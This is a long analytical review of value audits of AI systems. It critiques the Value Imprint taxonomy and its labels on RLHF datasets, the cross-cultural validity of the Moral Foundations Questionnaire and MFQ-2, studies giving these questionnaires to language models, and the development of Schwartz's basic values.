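| Civility and tolerance | Courtesy, modesty, patience | 11 | 7.6% |
| Empathy and helpfulness | Compassion, generosity, kindness | 8 | 6.1% |
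| Information seeking | Efficiency, desire fulfilment | 7 | 37.0% |

The two numerical columns rank the values in nearly opposite orders. Justice and rights has 33 works behind it and 3.1% of the data, while information seeking has seven works and 37%. Philosophers write about justice because they disagree about it, while people use chatbots for practical tasks such as finding recipes. Neither activity shows how much of a training dataset should concern justice, so the difference isn't evidence that the data neglects it.

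The number of works in a category doesn't affect the audit's calculations, since a category with seven works can receive as many labels as one with 33. But the literature can affect whether a category exists and what it covers. For instance, eight of the 15 works on duty and accountability came from *Science, Technology, & Human Values*, and the category's description includes the duties that technology practitioners owe to users. Half of the works on wisdom and knowledge came from *The Journal of Value Inquiry*, with four from its 2019 volume, mostly on wisdom and suffering, and three from its 2021 volume, on virtue and skill. If the journal had published articles on friendship instead, the list might have been different.

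Information seeking, the largest category in the data, seems to draw the least on the literature. Judging by their titles, at least four of its seven works are about utilitarianism or consequentialism, the view that an act's consequences determine whether it is right. Obi and colleagues, however, explain the category with examples such as asking for directions to the airport or for a recipe that uses what is in the fridge. The link may be that both the works and the examples concern getting results. They also describe the category as the most common one in the training data, so they must have written at least part of the description after looking at the data.

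"Value Imprint" defends building a list for AI instead of borrowing Schwartz's ten basic values. Schwartz's categories, such as hedonism and stimulation, describe what motivates people in general, and he developed them before modern chatbots existed. The paper argues that an auditor needs values that correspond to what AI systems do and to public concerns about accountability and harm. That is a reasonable case for a practical tool, but if auditors create a category for the main service that chatbots provide, they will find a lot of it in chatbots' training data. Many people would also hesitate to call a request for directions a value.

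### What the labels measured

The hand-labelled items came from a dataset that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released in 2022. Five researchers from India, the United States, Nigeria and Pakistan labelled them. After several rounds of discussion and practice, all five independently labelled the same 200 items and reached an agreement score of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They could therefore apply the list consistently, but the list may still be incomplete.

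The researchers then trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on 80% of the labelled items and tested it on the rest. It was right about 80% of the time. Its F1 score, which falls when a model misses cases or assigns a label wrongly, was 0.88 for justice and rights but only about 0.63 for empathy and 0.65 for well-being. They used the model to label the full Anthropic dataset and two others, about 410,000 texts in all. When they checked 500 of its labels, 84% were correct.

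| Share of items | Anthropic, by hand | Anthropic, preferred | Anthropic, rejected | WebGPT | Alpaca GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.7% | 33.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% | 66.6% |
| Information seeking | 37.0% | 31.7% | 31.8% | 5.7% | 26.5% |
| The other five combined | 32.3% | 34.5% | 34.5% | 16.2% | 7.0% |
| Justice and rights alone | 3.1% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 0.04% | 0.2% |

The small figures are unreliable. The 0.04% for justice in WebGPT is about eight of 19,578 texts, far too few to trust when the classifier mislabels around one text in six. The hand-labelled items were a random sample of the Anthropic data, so their shares should nearly match those for the full dataset. But the share for justice fell from 3.1% to 1.8%, a gap much too large to be chance in a sample of 6,501, and the two largest categories swapped places. Either the classifier errs in a consistent direction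 or the sample differed from the rest in a way the paper doesn't describe.

A more basic problem is that the seven categories have almost identical shares in the preferred and rejected answers, so the percentages give little sign that training on this data would favour any of them. The way Anthropic collected the data helps to explain this. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how people chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. Both versions of a conversation are therefore the same up to the final reply. The classifier read at most 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), about 100 words, so in longer conversations it probably read much the same text in both versions.

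The labels also seem to follow the subject of a conversation more than the values in the reply. In one of Obi and colleagues' examples, a user asks how to make society less beneficial to women, and the preferred reply goes along with the request. They filed this example under civility and tolerance, while noting that the reply was unethical. A count of such labels therefore measures how often civility came up, whether or not the model was civil.

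Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, audited the same dataset without a list of values and found a problem that the percentages do not show. They read about 4,200 replies marked as the less harmful choice, from the part of the dataset in which people tried to provoke harmful replies. Only 11.8% were acceptable refusals or helpful explanations. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed to give a useful answer, and 43.7% were harmful but less so than the alternative.

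Other researchers have studied the preferences themselves. *What's In My Human Feedback?* separates the preferences a dataset could reveal from those its annotators actually expressed, and reports that annotators of the Anthropic data tended to reject jokes and informality. *SEAL*, by Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, examines what models trained to predict preferences learn from such data. Both approaches come closer than counting labels to showing what the training rewards.

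### Why information came out on top

The methods used to collect the three datasets explain most of the main result. For the helpful part of the Anthropic data, Bai and colleagues told workers to ask for help or advice, or to give the model a task. Chehbouni and colleagues found that this part makes up about 73% of the dataset and covers topics such as cooking, history and holidays. Anthropic also recruited from a narrow pool of US-based workers on Mechanical Turk, and at an early stage about 20 of them had produced about 80% of the data.

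WebGPT was an OpenAI system that looked up answers on the web. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) took 98% of the questions for its comparisons from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. A dataset of such questions was almost certain to score highly on knowledge. Obi and colleagues also labelled only the first of the two answers to each question, whether or not people had preferred it.

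The third dataset, from Peng, Li and colleagues' *Instruction Tuning with GPT-4* (2023), contains answers written by OpenAI's GPT-4 and records no human preferences. The prompts came from an earlier dataset, Alpaca, which Stanford researchers had generated with another OpenAI model, according to *FANNO* (2024). Each of the 52,002 items that Obi and colleagues audited is an instruction with a single answer.

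The three datasets appeared between December 2021 and April 2023. In an article for The Conversation, Obi acknowledged that the companies might no longer use those versions, but researchers still use the Anthropic data. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) calls it a standard benchmark, and *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) found 3,873 flawed records in it, including some where the annotator had preferred a harmful instruction to a safe refusal. The audit is therefore useful for judging experiments that rely on this data, but it isn't evidence about the values of current commercial chatbots.

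### How the ranking depends on the grouping

The five smaller categories look minor partly because they are counted separately. If they were merged into one category, perhaps called "treating people well", it would cover 2,099 of the 6,501 hand-labelled items (32.3%), ranking second behind information seeking and just ahead of wisdom and knowledge. In the full Anthropic dataset, the merged category would rank first, with 34.5%.

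The same merger makes little difference elsewhere. In WebGPT the combined category has 16.2%, far below the 78.2% for wisdom and knowledge, and in the Alpaca data it ranks last, at 7.0%. The broader claim that information of one kind or another dominates also holds, since information seeking and wisdom together account for 68% of the hand-labelled items, 66% of the full Anthropic data, 84% of WebGPT and 93% of Alpaca. Regrouping can reverse a ranking when the shares are close, as in the Anthropic data, but not when one category has most of the items.

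Justice's last-place ranking is less secure. Obi and colleagues classified a request to compare Latinos to rats under civility and tolerance, although their own list of justice values includes equality and dignity. If they had classified all the civility items under justice instead, justice would have had 698 items (10.7%) and ranked third. That is an upper limit, because some of those items must concern ordinary politeness. Still, classifying a racist insult as a breach of manners or an injustice requires a moral judgment, and that judgment has a large effect on the result here.

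The line between information and well-being is also unclear. A question about where to get a flu vaccination was classified as information seeking, and one about how to lose ten pounds quickly was classified as well-being, though both users wanted practical health advice. If a tenth of the items in the two information categories fit well-being equally well, moving them would raise well-being from 5.9% to 12.7% and make it the third-largest category.

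### What the skewed search could have changed

The narrow search probably did not cause the main finding. Almost any list with a category for knowledge would show a lot of it in a collection of requests for explanations. The small share for justice was not due to neglect by philosophers either, because that category was based on more works than any other.

The search could have changed which values the audit was able to detect. Honesty was one of the few values that Bai and colleagues explicitly instructed their workers to reward. They told the workers that lying isn't helpful and asked them to choose the more helpful and honest reply. Obi and colleagues' list names integrity and trustworthiness, but not honesty. Both belong to a category that also covers obeying the law and protecting privacy, so even a large difference in honesty between preferred and rejected answers would be hard to see.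 The list doesn't name gratitude either, although three of the cited works are about it.

The researchers write that their "focus was primarily on Western values," which they attribute to both their sources and the datasets. They warn that the classifier might not work well on non-Western data, that another taxonomy could lead to a different interpretation, and that users should treat the percentages as pointers, not absolutes. Obi's article for The Conversation, the version that general readers saw in The Next Web, includes none of these warnings and describes the seven categories simply as human values.

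Values missing from a Western list could be present even in data from American workers, since Americans also look after ageing parents, keep religious rules and feel loyalty to their relatives. The list may well still capture most of what those workers talked about.

Obi and colleagues say that others can add values from other cultures under the seven categories. This would give labellers better guidance, but the audit would still report results only for these categories. If someone added filial piety under duty and accountability, advice to stay near a frail father would count towards the same total as advice not to rob someone.

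## The moral foundations questionnaire across cultures

According to moral foundations theory, people's moral judgments rest on several distinct concerns, such as care, loyalty and purity. Psychologists measure these concerns with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) or its 2023 revision, the MFQ-2, and AI auditors give both to language models. The theory is based on a broader reading of the literature than the Value Imprint list is, and psychologists have repeatedly checked whether its questionnaires work in other countries.

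### From published work to five foundations

Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph introduced moral foundations theory in 2004. They searched evolutionary psychology, cultural psychology and anthropology for the best candidates for the psychological "foundations" on which cultures build their moralities, according to *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023). The resulting list fits several earlier ones, including Richard Shweder's three ethics.

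Anthropological research influenced moral foundations theory. Shweder and his colleagues found that Brahmins in India considered it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death. A theory based only on harm and fairness has trouble explaining why, since nobody suffers or loses a fair share. Moral foundations theory can treat the rule as a matter of purity, which has no category in the Value Imprint list.

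In 2013 the theory's founders set out five criteria for a foundation. The concern should be common in people's judgments of others, provoke quick emotional reactions, be widespread across cultures, show signs of being innate, and fit an existing evolutionary model. The last criterion ties the list to the published record, because a concern that no theorist has yet explained in evolutionary terms would fall short, however many people hold it. The founders have never insisted on a fixed number of foundations, but most research has used five:

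- Care: protecting vulnerable people from harm.
- Fairness: treating people justly and not cheating.
- Loyalty: standing by one's group.
- Authority: respecting leaders and traditions.
- Purity: avoiding physical and spiritual contamination.

Researchers call care and fairness the individualizing foundations, because they protect individuals, and the other three the binding foundations, because they hold groups together.

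Graham and colleagues published the MFQ in 2011. It has six items for each foundation, three in each of two formats. In the relevance format, people rate how much a consideration matters when they decide whether something is right or wrong. One fairness item is "Whether or not some people were treated differently from others." In the judgment format, people rate how strongly they agree with a statement, such as the purity item that people should not do disgusting things, even if no one is harmed. Both formats use a scale from 0 to 5. A shorter version keeps 20 of the 30 items.

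The questionnaire's respondents were much less varied than the literature behind it. Graham and colleagues recruited them through YourMorals.org, a research website where visitors filled in questionnaires to learn about their own morals, and all of them answered in English. Kathryn Iurino and Gerard Saucier, psychologists at the University of Oregon, report that 94.7% of the participants came from Western industrialized democracies. The other 5.3% came from Eastern Europe, Latin America, Africa, the Middle East and the rest of Asia.

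Graham and colleagues found that Eastern participants cared more about loyalty and purity than Western participants did. But the participants were English speakers who had sought out a Western academic website, and as Atari and colleagues acknowledge, they probably did not represent their regions.

### The test in 27 countries

Iurino and Saucier (2020) gave the short form to about 8,000 people in 27 countries, recruiting them through universities and using an official language of each country. They randomly divided the countries into three sets of nine, spread across the world's regions. This let them revise the five-factor model if it failed in the first set, then test the revision on countries in the other sets.

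The model failed in all nine countries of the first set, which included the United States and Germany as well as India, Kenya and Malaysia. In each country, at least one estimated correlation between two foundations exceeded 1. No real correlation can exceed 1, so such an estimate usually means that the model treats two traits as separate when people's answers give no basis for telling them apart.

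Iurino and Saucier then removed differences between the nine countries' averages, pooled the answers, and searched for the five factors closest to those of 2011. Only 10 of the 20 items were most strongly related to the factor they were meant to measure. An item about compassion, meant to measure care, was more strongly related to fairness. One factor was mainly about love of country, and another mixed items on authority, loyalty and purity.

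They used this pattern to build a revised model in which some items could reflect more than one factor. The table shows the number of countries where each version produced a usable solution, meaning one without impossible estimates.

| Version of the model | First set | Second set | Third set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original five factors | 0 of 9 | Not tested | Not tested |
| First revision | Used to build it | 6 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
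| Second revision, with one item tied to a single factor | Not tested | 5 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

A usable solution can still describe the answers badly. One common measure of fit, the comparative fit index, runs from 0 to 1, and Iurino and Saucier treated values above 0.95 as ideal. Of the six countries in the second set where the first revision ran, only Morocco met that standard. When they fitted the six countries together, the index was 0.87 for configural invariance, 0.82 for metric invariance and 0.62 for scalar invariance, which is normally needed to compare national averages.

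Culture can't be the whole explanation, since the original model also failed in the United States and the revisions failed in England. Iurino and Saucier suggest several other possible causes. The short form has only four items per foundation, and the samples averaged about 300 people per country, much smaller than those in the 2011 study. Everyone answered the questions in the same order, which may have made answers to neighbouring items more alike. The participants were also paid, whereas the YourMorals visitors volunteered out of curiosity.

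However, the Social Axioms Survey, which measures general beliefs about how the world works, did better with the same people, failing to produce a usable solution in only two countries. Iurino and Saucier think this is likely because an international team developed it from the start. The comparison makes it harder to blame the participants or the sample sizes, although the two surveys also differ in subject and length.

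### How another study found five factors

Doğruyol, Alper and Yılmaz (2019), in *The Five-Factor Model of the Moral Foundations Theory Is Stable*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They also used the short form, in 30 societies, and found that the five-factor structure held in both WEIRD and non-WEIRD cultures. Their data probably came from Many Labs 2, since two of the researchers used that project's answers from 7,263 people in 30 societies for another study of moral foundations, *The link between intuitive thinking and social conservatism* (Yilmaz and Alper, 2019).

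Part of the disagreement may come from how the researchers grouped the countries. Iurino and Saucier first tested each country separately, while Doğruyol and colleagues compared WEIRD societies with non-WEIRD ones. Pooling countries can hide a failure in one of them. Suppose care and fairness correlate at 0.95 in one country, where people barely distinguish them, and at 0.45 in another. If the two samples have the same size, average and spread, the pooled correlation is 0.70. A researcher who saw only the pooled answers would conclude that the two foundations are related but distinct, which is wrong for the first country. Atari and colleagues also object to the two-group comparison, arguing that societies differ by degrees.

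The two studies also answer somewhat different questions. The same broad structure across cultures may be enough for a theorist who wants to know whether the five concerns exist everywhere, but an auditor who compares averages also needs equal loadings and intercepts. Doğruyol and colleagues found that the loadings differed between WEIRD and non-WEIRD cultures, so neither study supports comparing averages, and for an auditor they largely agree.

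Smaller comparisons show similar problems. Atari and two colleagues compared Iran with the United States in 2020, and the MFQ failed at all three levels of invariance. They also had trouble translating some items into Persian, including one about acts being wrong because they are "unnatural". A British study found that two factors, compassion and traditionalism, might describe the answers better than five. Earlier studies in several countries had favoured the five-factor model over simpler ones, but Atari and colleagues note that its fit was well below the usual standards in all of them.

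The problem also exists within countries. Davis and colleagues (2016) found that the five-factor model fitted poorly in an American sample with more Black participants than earlier studies had included. When they tested each foundation separately, the loadings matched between Black and White college students but the intercepts did not. A gap between the two groups' average scores could therefore reflect how they read the questions. An "American average" on the MFQ may also combine groups whose scores are not directly comparable, even though they answer in the same language.

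### The 2023 revision

Atari and colleagues wrote the MFQ-2 in response to this record. Three of them, Haidt, Graham and Koleva, had worked on the original questionnaire or the research that followed it, so the revision was partly a correction by the theory's founders.

The largest change in the MFQ-2 was to split fairness into equality and proportionality. Critics had complained that the theory neglected equality, and others had argued that rewarding people according to their contribution was a separate concern. Someone who wants equal incomes and someone who wants higher pay for harder work may both say that fairness matters a great deal, and they could get the same score on the old questionnaire. In the MFQ-2, one equality item is about whether the world would be better if everyone made the same amount of money, and one proportionality item is about whether hardworking people should end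 up with more. Across 19 countries, the average correlation between the two scores was only 0.21. It varied by country, from about zero in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates.

The team also dropped the relevance format, which had confused some researchers and made the scores less reliable. All 36 items are now statements that people rate from 1 (does not describe me at all) to 5 (describes me extremely well).

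| Study | Participants | Populations | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,360 | United States, India, Iran, Ecuador, China | Writing and selecting items |
| 2 | 3,902 | 19 others | Final selection and tests of invariance |
| 3 | 1,410 | Mostly the United States, with India and Canada | Comparison with the MFQ and other scales |

The researchers started from the literature, wrote 116 candidate items over seven meetings, and cut them to 90, 71, 50 and finally 36 as the answers came in. They chose culturally distant countries, and included Iran because the MFQ had worked so badly there. This is much better than testing a finished questionnaire abroad. But the participants' answers mostly served to remove items, and nobody asked them which concerns were missing. For example, the researchers dropped two equality items because they worked poorly in at least one of three countries.

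The test of invariance in Study 2 was more lenient than the one Iurino and Saucier used. The questionnaire would almost certainly fail a test that required every loading and intercept to be exactly equal across 19 countries. Atari and colleagues instead used the alignment method, which looks for a solution where most of these numbers are nearly equal across countries and a few differ a lot. They then counted the exceptions and accepted a foundation if these made up no more than 25% of its loadings or intercepts.

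| Foundation | Intercepts out of line |
|---|---|
| Care | 5.3% |
| Proportionality | 11.4% |
| Authority | 16.7% |
| Equality | 21.9% |
| Loyalty | 24.6% |
| Purity | 39.5% |

Five of the six foundations passed. Each foundation has six items, which gives 114 intercepts across the 19 countries. Loyalty's 24.6% represents 28 of them, and one more would have put it over the limit. Purity clearly failed, and the researchers advise caution in comparing its averages across countries. The least consistent purity item describes the human body as a temple that houses something sacred.

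Evidence for the six-factor structure is also somewhat mixed. When Atari and colleagues fitted it across the 19 countries by the conventional method, the comparative fit index was 0.896, below the 0.95 that Iurino and Saucier aimed for. Two other measures of fit met the usual standards, and Atari and colleagues regard the result as strong evidence that the structure holds. At the least, the MFQ-2 seems to work better across cultures than the MFQ did.

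The distinction between individualizing and binding foundations did not hold as well across countries. In American data, care and equality formed one cluster and the other four foundations formed another. Of the 19 countries, only Ireland and New Zealand showed the same split. Peru also had two clusters, but the foundations were grouped differently, and in the other 16 countries all six formed a single cluster. An auditor who reports that a model is "individualizing" is therefore using a term that fits Americans better than most of the people in Study 2.

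The 19 countries in Study 2 are varied but leave large gaps. Japan was the only one in Asia east of the Persian Gulf, and the participants used just six languages. The study included neither the United States nor China, so it did not test the MFQ-2's invariance between the two countries that AI auditors may most want to compare.

### Trainee teachers in Ghana

In *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation*, Wild, Fobi and Möhring (2025) examined the MFQ-2 in Ghana, where nobody had used it before. They reanalysed the answers of 1,049 trainee teachers at a university there, who had completed the questionnaire in English. The six-factor model fitted well, with a comparative fit index of 0.98. However, a model with one general factor scored 0.956 on the same index, so the good fit only modestly supports six separate foundations.

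Purity was again the weakest of the six. Its reliability, which measures how consistently a scale's items go together, was below 0.6, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. The higher-level individualizing and binding orientations had an estimated correlation of 0.97, which makes them almost indistinguishable.

The questionnaire passed every level of invariance between men and women, which supports comparing their scores within this group, but Wild and colleagues did not test Ghanaians against any other nationality. They also suggest that the MFQ-2 may overlook some principles that matter in Ghana. About half the students were Akan, the country's largest ethnic group, and writers on Akan ethics emphasize hospitality and obligations to ancestors. The MFQ-2 has no items on either, an omission that a good statistical fit can't reveal.

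### Giving the questionnaire to language models

Auditors usually give a model the instructions and one item at a time, and tell it to reply with only a number. They repeat each question and average the results, because a model's answers can vary from run to run. They may also change the language or tell the model that it comes from a certain country.

The early results are now mainly of historical interest. *AI Psychometrics* compared several older models with politically moderate Americans and found that the models emphasized authority, loyalty and purity more, a pattern usually associated with conservatives. In most later studies, models put care first. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) gave the MFQ to models in six languages and found fairly high care scores in most of them, while scores on the other foundations varied considerably by language.

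*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most informative comparison of countries. The researchers gave the MFQ-2 to ten American and ten Chinese models, including Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. They tested each model in English and in Chinese, and in each language they told it that it was from China, that it was from the United States, or nothing about its origin. Each model took the questionnaire 20 times in each of these six conditions, for a total of 86,400 requests. The researchers compared the models' answers with data that Atari and colleagues had collected from 517 Chinese and 515 American participants.

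Some people, and some models, choose high numbers for everything. To remove this tendency, Haslett and colleagues standardized each set of 36 answers by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. They then measured how closely a person's standardized answers, $p_i$, matched a model's, $m_i$:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\sum_i p_i m_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i m_i^2}}$$

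This is the cosine similarity, which equals the ordinary correlation for standardized answers. It is 1 if the person and the model rank and space the items identically, and 0 if their answers are unrelated.

All 20 models were more similar to the American participants than to the Chinese participants, by about 0.175 on average. When the researchers assigned no nationality, this gap did not differ detectably between models from Chinese companies and the other models. In the full experiment, matching the language to the participants' country raised similarity by 0.017, and matching the assigned nationality raised it by 0.014, both far less than the gap.

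The gap shrank by about a third when Haslett and colleagues left out the care items, which Americans and models rated higher than any others but Chinese participants rated only average. Leaving out authority or loyalty made the gap larger. The size of the apparent American bias therefore depends on which foundations are on the list, but dropping any single one would not have reversed it. The researchers suggest that training models to be harmless pushes them towards care, which the theory defines as the opposite of harm.

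In the human data, the average Chinese answers were slightly more similar to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese participants. This is strange for a measure of national values, and it may mean that the Chinese participants varied more among themselves or answered less consistently. Either would lower their similarity to any fixed profile, including a model's. Haslett and colleagues checked this and found that the difference in similarity favouring Americans was much larger for every model than for the Chinese average, so greater variety among the Chinese participants probably doesn't fully explain the models' results.

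The second questionnaire, 19 World Values Survey questions about whether acts such as divorce or euthanasia can be justified, supports the same conclusion. Here the average Chinese answers did resemble those of individual Chinese participants more than those of Americans, as one would expect, and the models' answers were still closer to the Americans'. The main analysis left out five models that refused some of the questions. The finding that these models leaned American is fairly convincing, but the MFQ-2 alone would be weak evidence for it. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones might respond differently.

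### Asking models about other people

In another kind of audit, a model predicts human answers instead of giving its own. Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026) compared models' estimates for 48 countries with survey answers from 90,802 people in *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* that the team asked several GPT models how the average person in each country would answer each item, repeating each question ten times, and also tested models from Meta and Google.

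The models tended to overestimate the moral concerns of people in Western countries and underestimate those of people elsewhere. Their estimates were least accurate for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. Because the survey was online, the researchers collected new answers from 4,666 people in nine countries, using local languages for both the people and the models. The models still underestimated the moral concerns of non-Western populations.

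Part of this pattern could come from the questionnaire. In Atari and colleagues' 19 countries, people in societies more distant from the United States tended to score higher on all six foundations, although the result for equality was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. These people may have stronger moral concerns, or they may be more willing to choose a 4 or a 5. If the second explanation is even partly true, a model could describe a country's priorities correctly and still appear to underestimate its people's moral concerns. Purity, one of the foundations the models underestimated in most countries, is also the one that failed the invariance test.

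However, Dolan reports that Zewail and colleagues found the same pattern in data from 63 countries, using a different theory of morality. This makes it less likely that the pattern comes from a fault specific to the MFQ-2. It doesn't rule out a general difference in how people use rating scales, which could affect both questionnaires.

### Can a model's score match a country's?

The same purity score may reflect different levels of concern in different countries. New Zealand averaged 2.58 and Argentina 2.60, but in Argentina the intercepts of all six purity items were out of line with the general pattern. The two countries may therefore differ in their concern for purity, and a model that scored 2.6 might not match either of them.

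Care is a safer basis for comparison, since about 95% of its intercepts were invariant across groups. This slightly strengthens the main result of Haslett and colleagues, which depended heavily on care, but the support is indirect because none of the participants in the invariance test answered in Chinese. Standardizing the answers doesn't solve this problem, because it removes a person's general preference for high numbers but not the effect of any Chinese wording that made the care items harder to agree with.

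Even a questionnaire that worked identically in every country might not work on a model. Invariance tests compare groups of respondents, and 20 runs of one model are more like one person answering 20 times than a sample of 20 people. Researchers can treat many models as a group, but doing so with other questionnaires has produced poor results. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes earlier research in which three models took a standard personality test. Their answers did not show the structure found in people, and they tended to agree with statements and their opposites alike, by up to 1.5 points on the scale.

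A model's tendency to agree with every statement would be hard to notice in the MFQ-2, because agreement raises the score on all 36 items. Such a model would score high on all six foundations. If some items were reversed, an auditor could at least see that the model's answers contradict each other.

A model's answers may also be a poor guide to its behavior. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) cites a study by Nunes and colleagues in which models' MFQ answers were inconsistent with their judgments of short stories about wrongdoing. For similar reasons, *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that researchers should validate psychometric tests on models before interpreting the scores, and *One Model, Many Morals* relies mainly on models' decisions, using the MFQ as a supplementary check.

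Audits sometimes mislabel the values they measure. *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the MFQ-2 but lists its foundations as care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. The questionnaire was designed to replace fairness with equality and proportionality. It also has no liberty scale, so a liberty score from such an audit would describe something the questionnaire doesn't measure.

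Narrower comparisons avoid some of these problems. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) uses a Norwegian version of the MFQ and a reference sample of 1,282 Norwegians who answered the same text. Differences between translations don't matter when the comparison uses one country and one language, though the model may still interpret the items differently from the Norwegians. Developers can also avoid human averages by giving one model the same items before and after a change in its training. A higher loyalty score would show that the change had affected its answers about loyalty, and the developers could then check whether its advice had changed too.

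## Schwartz's basic values across cultures and in AI tests

Schwartz's ten basic values, the list that AI auditors use most, grew out of a questionnaire by the American psychologist Milton Rokeach. Rokeach had no theory of what kinds of values exist, so he aimed for broad coverage. Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, explains that Rokeach gathered values from the literature, from interviews in Michigan and from words for personality traits. Rokeach then cut the collection to 36 values that differed in meaning and that people did not tend to rate alike. He wanted these to suit any country, but in 1973 he wrote that nobody could yet claim they did.

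Schwartz, who worked at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, included 56 values in the Schwartz Value Survey (SVS). About two thirds of Rokeach's values reappear there under the same names, including freedom and equality. Other SVS values, such as reciprocation of favours and accepting one's portion in life, have no counterpart in Rokeach's list. Schwartz reports that his ten categories cover nearly every entry in several other lists, including the Chinese Value Survey and lists by researchers in Australia, Israel and Zimbabwe.

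The SVS includes "honoring parents and elders", which is much closer to filial piety than anything in the Value Imprint list. An auditor who reports results for all 56 values counts advice to stay near a frail father under that item. If the auditor reports only the ten broader values, the same advice counts as conformity, along with politeness and obedience.

People rate each of the 56 values as a guiding principle in their lives, from 7 (of supreme importance) to 0 (not important) and −1 (opposed to my values). Schwartz included the negative rating because people in one culture may reject a goal that people in another admire. He chose ratings over rankings partly so that researchers could add local values without affecting the ratings of the others.

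### How ten values came to form a circle

Schwartz derived the ten categories from theory. He reasoned that every society has to meet people's biological needs, coordinate their dealings with one another and keep its groups going, and that people turn these requirements into goals they can talk about. Conformity, for example, follows from the need to restrain impulses that would hurt others. He chose 52 of the 56 values to represent the ten categories and the other four to test for a possible eleventh, spirituality.

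Earlier versions of the theory had fewer categories. In *Toward a Theory of the Universal Content and Structure of Values* (1990), Schwartz and Wolfgang Bilsky found seven, none called tradition or stimulation, in samples from Australia, Finland, Hong Kong, Spain and the United States. The same seven had appeared in earlier samples from Germany and Israel.

The theory also predicts which values are compatible and which conflict. Someone intent on personal success may neglect people who need help, so achievement conflicts with benevolence. Benevolence and conformity are compatible because both involve behaving in ways that close associates approve of. Schwartz arranged the ten values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other. Openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) lies opposite conservation (tradition, conformity and security), and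 self-enhancement (power and achievement) lies opposite self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence). Hedonism falls between openness to change and self-enhancement.

To test the circle, Schwartz correlated the ratings of the 56 values within each sample and used a computer to map them, placing values with similar correlations close together. He then checked whether lines from the centre could divide the map into ten wedges, one for each category. He counted a wedge if at least 70% of the values in it were ones he had judged in advance could express that category's goal.

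In *Universals in the content and structure of values* (1992), Schwartz concluded from evidence from 20 countries that the categories, and most of the single values, had reasonably similar meanings in most groups. A map averaged over the first 36 samples matched the theory perfectly, partly because he had revised the theory to fit by moving tradition behind conformity, further from the centre, where it had appeared in the data.

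By 1994 Schwartz had results from 25,863 people in 97 samples and 44 countries. The last two columns of the table show how often each value had its own wedge, and how often it had its own wedge or shared one with a value next to it in the theory.

| Value | Central goal | Own wedge | Own or shared wedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Status and control over people and resources | 92% | 94% |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | 94% | 96% |
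| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | 79% | 94% |
| Stimulation | Excitement and novelty | 70% | 99% |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | 75% | 100% |
| Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | 74% | 100% |
| Benevolence | Welfare of people one is close to | 63% | 100% |
| Tradition | Respect for customs and religion | 89% | 99% |
| Conformity | Restraint of acts that upset others | 60% | 100% |
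| Security | Safety and stability | 74% | 99% |

Schwartz also counted the swaps of neighbouring values needed to turn each sample's order into the predicted one. The median was 1.7. Ten samples needed none, including one of Brazilian students. A sample of teachers in Taiwan needed seven, too many to rule out a random order, and samples of students in India and teachers in Mexico each needed 6.5. The fit was somewhat better in Europe and other Western countries than in East Asia and South America.

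These samples were broad by the standards of psychology, but 83 of the 97 consisted of schoolteachers or university students. No Arab country took part. The only sub-Saharan African countries were Zimbabwe and South Africa, and the South African adults were white. Schwartz acknowledged that the test covered only literate cultures.

### Why a universal list can still be incomplete

Schwartz's case for near-universality is strong. The contrast between openness and conservation appeared in 96 of the 97 samples, and the contrast between self-enhancement and self-transcendence in 94. In 84% of samples, each of the ten values had its own wedge or shared one with a neighbour, and a follow-up analysis attributed most of the mixing between neighbours to random variation. Of the 56 single values, 44 landed in the expected wedge in at least three quarters of samples. Teachers, students and other adults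 fitted the theory about equally well. Spirituality was also tested and failed, which shows that the test could rule out a value.

Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, found considerable agreement across countries on which values matter most. Benevolence, universalism and self-direction usually come near the top, and power near the bottom. A chatbot that puts benevolence first and power last therefore resembles people in most countries, so the ranking alone is not a sign of Western bias.

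All this shows that people in very different places recognize the ten values, but not that the list is complete. Schwartz wrote that nobody could say definitively whether an important value was missing, but he made two checks. First, he encouraged the researchers who ran the survey abroad to add values that they thought it lacked. Those in ten countries added as many as ten each, and almost all the additions fell where he would have expected, such as chastity within tradition. Second, he looked for empty areas on the maps. Leaving out a whole group of values, such as those for openness, reliably produced a gap, but the full list left no large ones.

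Both checks are less demanding than they sound. The ten wedges cover the entire map, so any added value must fall in one of them. To form its own category, it would need several related values near it. This happened once, when four values about good citizenship formed a separate region among Polish teachers, but among Polish students the same four fell within security. The search for gaps could reveal a value missing from the circle, but probably not one unrelated to both broad contrasts, because its absence would leave no gap on a flat map.

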